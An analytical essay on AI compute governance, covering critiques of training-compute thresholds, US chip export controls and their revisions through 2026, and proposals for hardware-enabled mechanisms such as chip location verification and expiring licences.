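In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do and an even worse predictor of the harm it may cause. Hooker's earlier essay on the hardware lottery showed how chips shape the choice of algorithms.

Some of the evidence comes from small models that beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Hooker attributes such results to better data, better training methods and extra work after pre-training. Researchers have also often failed to predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody can say whether 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is the right threshold. According to Hooker, neither the White House nor the EU clearly justified its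 choice.

Comparing the models by size somewhat overstates the problem, because a threshold counts compute, not parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took roughly five times as much compute, although it has more than 22 times as many parameters. A fivefold difference in the wrong direction is still a serious error for a measure that is supposed to track capability. However, both models are below 10²⁵, so the example is weak evidence about whether a threshold picks out the most capable models of its day.

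Hooker also objects that the early thresholds covered almost no models, while models far below them already produced toxic text and leaked private data. Heim and Koessler agree that small models can do such harm, but would address it with rules that apply regardless of compute, such as copyright, privacy and anti-discrimination law. They reserve thresholds for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. They think Hooker overlooks this limited purpose and misdescribes the regulations that already use thresholds.

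Hooker wants a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures instead of using compute alone. Heim and Koessler also want updates and additional measures, so the main practical disagreement is whether compute alone is good enough to start the process.

A moving threshold would solve the problem of a growing number of covered models, since it could always apply to, say, the top few per cent of new ones. But it would suit some dangers better than others. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear the following year, yet a percentile rule would eventually stop covering it and any new model like it. An index based on capability tests would avoid this but would require testing many more models.

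Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and might have to comply with such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, draws on the essay and recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere's interest does not make the argument wrong, and parts of it still hold. The objection that the thresholds cover no models is out of date, since Grok 4 and several others are now above 10²⁶ FLOP.

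### Inference and distillation

A model's capabilities no longer depend only on its training. Developers can have it write out long chains of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer. They can also connect it to tools and let it work in a loop as an agent. In 2024, Hooker identified extra computation during use as a gap, and it has since become central to how the best systems work.

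In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach and found that none imposes duties on inference. He suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a developer could match a regulated model with a hundredth of its training compute.

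*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, but adding it to the training total would not work well. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A user who had Llama 3.1 405B make a thousand attempts at a problem, at 10,000 tokens each, would use about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the training compute, so it would barely change the total. A popular service running the same model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 12 trillion tokens of ordinary answers, without making the model any more dangerous. The developer also cannot know before release how much people will use the model.

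Ansari therefore looks at ways to supervise models while they run, such as checking the identity of cloud customers, keeping records of use and verifying which model a provider is running. He rates 20 mechanisms and judges that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. He rates none as adequate against a capable state running its own models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was more cautious on the other two.

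Distillation, which New York's original act briefly covered, creates a different gap in the rules. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student" that keeps much of its ability. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could come close to its teacher's ability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The EU's AI Act can still cover such a student because it lets officials classify a model by benchmarks and other evidence as well as by compute. The American state definitions have no such alternative. A company that distils its own frontier model still has duties for the teacher, but a competitor that trains a student on the answers of another company's model may have none.

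These gaps matter most if a government relies on a threshold to prevent danger, not just to trigger an inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that such a rule works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Training spread over many small clusters would weaken the first condition, while distillation and heavy use of inference weaken the second. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine but cannot govern what happens after training.

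### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In September 2026 several industry leaders called for slower AI progress, and some of their proposals also work through developers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) lists the essay's three steps as outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

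To coordinate on pace, companies would have to agree on how to measure it. They could use training compute, although it doesn't fully capture capabilities gained through inference and distillation, or they could use chip purchases. Embedded evaluators could at least assess capabilities without relying on either measure.

The White House accord of 29 September also relies on supervision inside companies. Its signatories commit to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Nvidia signed it along with five companies that develop AI models. The accord is voluntary, so it provides a weaker basis for audits than the Illinois law, which will require them only of large developers.

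### The case against targeting chips

A government can use both compute thresholds and chip controls. Other writers argue that controlling chips is itself a mistake. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, contends that American restrictions may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who are short of chips have to find efficient methods, while those with plenty can solve problems by using more chips. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the methods.

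The commentary also mentions a black market in restricted chips and the renting of chips in another country over the internet. Broad controls also cost American companies foreign sales. The commentary recommends domestic investment and regulation that favours innovation, but does not propose rules on uses as a substitute for the controls. It discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings.

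The commentary gives too little evidence for the claim that restrictions speed up Chinese AI. It relies on DeepSeek's reported training costs, which it treats as unconfirmed. Even if the figures are right, one company's success does not show what it would have achieved with more chips. Competitors with plenty of chips can also benefit from efficient methods, and can copy any that are published.

A second argument for regulating models instead of chips is that limits on chips also affect people who use them for other purposes. The data-centre GPUs used to train chatbots can also be used to forecast the weather or help search for new drugs. A limit on GPUs can make all these activities more expensive, while a rule on models or uses can leave most of them unaffected. The effect depends on the limit. An export ban on the fastest chips doesn't raise costs for a domestic weather service, but a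 cap on worldwide production would raise the price it pays for chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, propose a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around new tools. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including hardware controls. They argue that such policies would need ever stricter enforcement, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also leave society dependent on those companies' security.

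They would put the effort into resilience instead, which means making attacks less likely to succeed and the damage easier to repair. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider can see suspicious links and mass mailings, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Software companies can also use AI to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them.

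Resilience works best against harms that happen often and that society can survive, because defenders learn from each attack. It works less well against a biological weapon, where the first successful attack might kill many people. The case for resilience also depends on slow adoption. If AI spreads through the economy in a few years, institutions will have less time to build defences. But most resilience measures, such as better software security, are worth having whichever forecast is right, and they do not require governments to agree about chips.

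Parts of the EU AI Act already regulate how AI is used. The Act bans certain practices and imposes stricter duties on AI in areas such as education, hiring and public services, regardless of the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler support this approach and say that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. An unfair hiring system can harm applicants even if its model is very small.

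Rules on uses are weaker when the developer is also the user, because a company can run a powerful model internally for months without selling it. California tries to address this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials need some way to decide which developers must report, so the law again relies on a compute threshold.

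*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London research institute Chatham House, says the belief that chips are a permanent chokepoint is outdated, because smuggling is reportedly widespread and developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient inference. It adds that countries now also compete over how quickly and effectively they put models to use. Smaller models become more valuable as people adopt them for specific tasks, even if their developers did not have the most advanced chips.

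Yet Chatham House does not recommend dropping export controls, and it accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It wants to add compute thresholds, restrictions on who may send which queries to a model and at what scale, and identity checks for cloud access to the most advanced systems. An adversary would find it harder to get around all of these measures than any one of them.

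Restrictions on queries work only while a company keeps the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does, anyone with enough chips can run the model. Chips are then one of the few things a government can still withhold from a foreign user.

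## Proposals that restrict who may buy chips

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US government to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The government has rewritten these export controls almost every year, sometimes to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under a limit, and sometimes because officials changed their minds about how much companies should be allowed to sell.

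### The case for export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, makes the official case for restricting chip sales to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argues that China could use advanced chips to train AI models that could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning, and help guide drones, missiles and cyberattacks. China aims to surpass the United States and its allies militarily, and the bureau believes that selling it the chips would help it do so.

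Supporters add that Chinese developers are shorter of chips than of any other input, since they have good engineers and can read the same published research as everyone else. A leaked transcript from 2026 fits this view. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

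A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run, which matters more as companies and armies use AI agents. Some supporters also hope that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to be careful, though that depends on how the developers use the lead.

The main objection, raised soon after the rules were introduced, is that foreign products, including Chinese ones, will replace American ones. A member of Congress passed on this warning in a comment on the 2022 version. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and wanted the controls to be as narrow as possible. It did not accept that it should have moved more slowly, and wrote that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

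Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan. Since 2023 the controls have depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered, because Chinese companies had reportedly been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Officials presume that they will refuse a licence for China and grant one for many other countries on the list.

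### From link speed to performance density

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on a measure that multiplied speed by bit length and its links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Large training runs need both fast chips and fast links, so the combination seemed a reasonable way to identify training chips.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They kept the processing speed of the originals but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second, so exporters could sell them without a licence. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023 the bureau had concluded that chips outside the rule could be nearly as good for training as those inside it. That month it dropped link speed as a test, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains,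 and relied on two other measures.

The first is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Data sheets count each of these steps as two operations, hence the 2. With the H100's data-sheet speeds, this gives

989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits

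The rule takes the highest value, which for the H100 is more than three times the limit of 4,800.

The two results are almost the same because the H100's speed doubles at 8 bits. If the rule counted operations alone, a chip could be above the limit at 8 bits and below it at 16, and its status would depend on which figure officials used. Multiplying by bit length avoids this problem. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, so advertising its speed in a different number format does not change whether it reaches the limit. The rule also ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

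A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the rule. Suppose a manufacturer divided an H100 into seven smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 2,260, well under 4,800, and a buyer could simply order seven times as many. The second measure prevents this:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. An H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of 19.4. Dividing the chip into seven smaller ones leaves the density unchanged, because area and performance shrink together. The strictest controls therefore cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive. Only area made with modern, non-planar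 transistors counts, so adding silicon from an older process does not lower the density.

A middle tier covers slower data-centre chips. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Export to China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
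| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No licence needed under these limits |
| RTX 4090 | 5,286 | 609 | 8.7 | Controlled, but a licence exception is available |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | Exempt |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rule came out. Its TPP is 32 points below the middle tier's first limit, and its density is just under the second. It uses a die as large as the H100's to deliver less than a sixth of the processing performance, so complying with the density limit took a lot of silicon.

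### What the rule says about gaming cards

The RTX 4090 is a consumer GPU that Nvidia released in 2022. At 8 bits it performs up to 660.8 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 660.8 × 8, or about 5,286. That is above 4,800 and slightly above the A100's TPP.

The RTX 4090 is a controlled chip under the new rule. A note to the entry on advanced chips exempts a chip only if it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 meets the first condition but fails the second. Accounts of its legal status conflict. Many news reports called it banned in China, while the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the rule excluded "certain high end gaming chips".

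However, the same note refers sellers of such cards to a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence. To use it for China, the seller needs a written purchase order, must not sell to a military user, and must notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. The 2023 rule therefore restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China without banning them.

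The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split the exception in two. Sales to China still required notice, but a new exception allowed sales to many other listed countries without notice.

Nvidia also made a slower card, the RTX 4090D, that needed no permission. It has about 11% fewer active processing units than the RTX 4090, which lowers its 8-bit speed to about 588.5 trillion operations per second and its TPP to about 4,708. It meets both conditions of the exemption because of this lower TPP and because Nvidia sells it to gamers. An otherwise identical chip sold for data centres would fall under the strictest controls because of its density of 7.7, so a chip's legal status can depend on how the manufacturer sells it.

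The bureau added the exemption to keep the new limits from covering a growing number of ordinary chips. But the threshold of 4,800 is fixed, and the best gaming cards get faster with each generation, so more of them will need the exemption unless officials raise the threshold. How much the exemption weakens the controls depends on whether large numbers of gaming cards can do the work of data-centre chips.

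### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion rule, covered large clusters of advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published.

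The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. Most countries were in between, each with an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Orders below 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the allowance, and companies that met security conditions could build more.

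The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Without it, a country denied a training cluster could have obtained a finished model and run it on the chips it had.

Chip companies and governments in the middle group, including some American allies, protested the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the administration formally removed it, including the licensing of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American export law therefore again controls mainly hardware and the technology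 for making it.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

TPP measures only arithmetic performance, but memory speed often determines how quickly a language model can produce text. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes of data per second, more than the H100's 3.35, so the H20 was good for inference even though it was weak by the legal definition.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia disclosed a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. China also barred state-funded data centres from using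 foreign AI chips.

President Trump went much further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, more memory, and 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped managed sales would slow China's efforts to build its own chips, while the United States held back the newer Blackwell generation.

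A rule of January 2026 set the terms. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, the bureau replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Sales may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.
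- Buyers must follow compliance procedures, including customer screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The chips also carry a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions reports that this detour made Chinese officials fear hidden vulnerabilities in the chips.

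Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow. In January 2026 Chinese authorities gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By May the US Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, together about 5% of what the three companies had permission to buy. China's economic planning agency approved each purchase separately and wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

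Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason.

About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales that quarter, or the count is too high. If the count is right, the chips have about 40% of the processing performance of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, so the effect of the H200 policy depends heavily on whether Beijing lets them in.

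So far Beijing has limited the flow of H200 chips to China more than Washington has. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. This is awkward for the officials who wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, since Beijing can protect its own manufacturers by refusing American ones. It also means that the opposite fear, that H200s would let Chinese developers catch up, has not yet been fairly tested.

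### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A ban on finished chips encourages Chinese companies to make their own, so the United States also restricts the machines they would need. The 2022 rules covered equipment for making advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised those controls. American companies make only some of the machines. Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the others, and both countries introduced their own restrictions in 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

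In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended American jurisdiction to more equipment made abroad and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits next to an AI processor and supplies it with data. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying advanced AI in China and impairing its chip industry. The memory controls sensibly complement the limits on total processing performance (TPP).

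Chinese companies can also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. In October 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a die made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed in January. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect this to immediately disrupt some chip designers in Israel.

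Huawei's limited output suggests that these controls matter. According to the leaked DeepSeek transcript, Huawei can make about 750,000 AI chips in 2026, which all Chinese developers must share. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips, and that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference and Nvidia's for training. Equipment controls are probably one reason for the shortage, but building an advanced chip industry is slow and difficult even without them.

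### Renting chips abroad

A company in China that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in another country. The chip could stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while the customer sent its data and programs over the internet. The bureau had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because this was a service and nothing was shipped to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies.

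The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work. It also applies to chips already installed, so an operator that later takes on such customers needs permission too. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

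Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. They could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but one like Grok 4 would take more than 60 years. The limit therefore allows research and the training of models well behind the frontier. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies.

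The legal basis is uncertain. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology, and the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. It now claims its 2023 rule already prohibited many of these rentals, because the chips were "for an entity" in China. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to challenge the claim in court.

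The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The administration has thus brought back part of the worldwide licensing it had abandoned, but only for a few countries.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new restrictions could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that the restrictions would not affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, they will change who uses the chips without reducing the number Nvidia sells.

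### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Nvidia chips worth at least $1 billion had entered China in the three months after the H20 restrictions.

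The range is wide because researchers rely on court cases, sellers' claims and trade figures, and successful smugglers leave little evidence. Even so, the central estimate is seven times the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had legally brought to the mainland by August 2026. If that estimate is roughly right, smuggling has at times supplied China with a larger number of advanced Nvidia chips than licensed trade has.

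Smuggling on that scale weakens the controls but does not make them pointless. American companies run single clusters of more than 100,000 chips, while smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, who pay more and cannot rely on the manufacturer for repairs. The 2026 rule is meant to reduce diversion by requiring exporters and data centres to check who owns their customers. Because these checks rely on paperwork, some proposals would have the chips report their location.

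## Proposals that build limits into chips

Once an exporter has shipped a chip, officials have few ways to find out where it goes or what it does. Some engineers and lawmakers therefore propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware that report, verify or limit how people use it. Because firmware is partly software, these proposals also depend on code the manufacturer can change later.

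### The case for controls inside the chip

An export ban blocks sales to weather services as well as weapons laboratories. If a built-in mechanism could confirm that a chip was still in a Malaysian data centre, American officials could approve sales to Malaysia that they might otherwise refuse. If it could also identify the kind of program the chip was running, a government could leave climate simulations alone and ask questions only about very large training runs. This would restrict only the dangerous use and let most users keep their chips.

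This evidence would also help enforce laws on large models, which now depend on what developers report about themselves. Rival states could check each other's training runs without seeing the models. A government could also tighten or relax a control inside the chip after the sale, whereas an export ban takes effect only at the sale.

The case for restricting only dangerous uses of chips depends mostly on being able to prove what a chip is running, which is much harder than proving where it is.

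Most of the designs start from features that Nvidia already sells. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. The chip signs messages with this key, so an outsider can check which chip sent a message and whether it is running Nvidia's own firmware. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who wanted to keep their data private. It could also support proofs about workloads, but Ansari notes that it did not yet work across many GPUs at once, which a large training run would require.

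Ansari's taxonomy of hardware controls, published in April 2026, rates each control by how close it is to being used. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it is only a concept.

| Design | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Commercial software | Near-term; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
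| Licences that expire | Some components, but no AI chip that works this way | Requires R&D |
| Limits on linking chips | Fast links within groups, but no enforced limit outside them | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A design on paper and some components | Requires R&D |
| Slowing AI workloads | A simulation | Not rated |

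### Location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. The reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is usually much closer than 1,500 kilometres. Timing its replies to several servers in known locations can narrow down where it is.

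According to research that Ansari cites, several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This design is the cheapest in the taxonomy relative to what it offers.

Nvidia already has a commercial tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the server and sends it to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool became generally available in May 2026 and works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support cryptographic proof of identity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay as well as server data. Ansari's "near-term" rating is therefore slightly out of date for software.

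On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no penalties. The article puts the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, the central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000.

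Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. Over fibre, 20 miles changes the reply time by only a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. A chip's location also doesn't show whether a Chinese company is renting it.

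### Licences that expire

A licensed chip would need regular permission to keep working at full speed. In James Petrie's design, which Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block does the following:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a key built into the chip and adds to its usage allowance.
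4. The allowance falls as the chip works. If it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the circuitry and the chip no longer functions.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

A milder version from the research institute RAND, called offline licensing, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. An H100 could then perform about 10 trillion 16-bit operations per second, far too few to train a frontier model. RAND compares the idea to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features in processors they already own. However, Intel's customers want the extra features, while the limit on an AI chip would have to work even if the owner tried to avoid it.

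A licence could also depend on the chip's location or cover only a fixed amount of calculation. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, although Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Tamper-resistant counters could help a government enforce a training compute threshold directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If development started at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

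### Limits on linking chips

Because large training runs need fast links between thousands of chips, a "fixed set" design would allow such links only among chips in an approved group, or pod. One version, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit each chip's communication outside its pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

At 1 gigabyte per second per link, ordinary training would be far slower. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of 16-bit corrections is about 810 gigabytes, which would take 13.5 minutes to send over a single link. Sixteen links in parallel would still need about 51 seconds, while a normal training cluster makes such an exchange every few seconds.

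This design is attractive because it doesn't have to recognise what a program does. A company could serve a chatbot or analyse medical images within a pod without an inspector needing to see its data. But large scientific simulations also need many connected chips, and Ansari found no published analysis of a speed that would stop frontier training without affecting those simulations.

Better training methods also weaken the case for building limits into chips. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. Those models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody knows whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, a limit already built into a chip would be hard to revise.

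### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against rules, keep records and block forbidden operations. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may disable itself permanently.

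A developer could use the chip's records to show how much compute a training run took or which data went into it, without publishing the model or the data. It could also show that it had not carried out a forbidden operation, because the records would account for everything the chip did. A chip sold under today's thresholds could also follow new ones in five years, which a fixed limit on link speed would not allow.

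Nobody has built the whole system. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari says nobody has published a figure for how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

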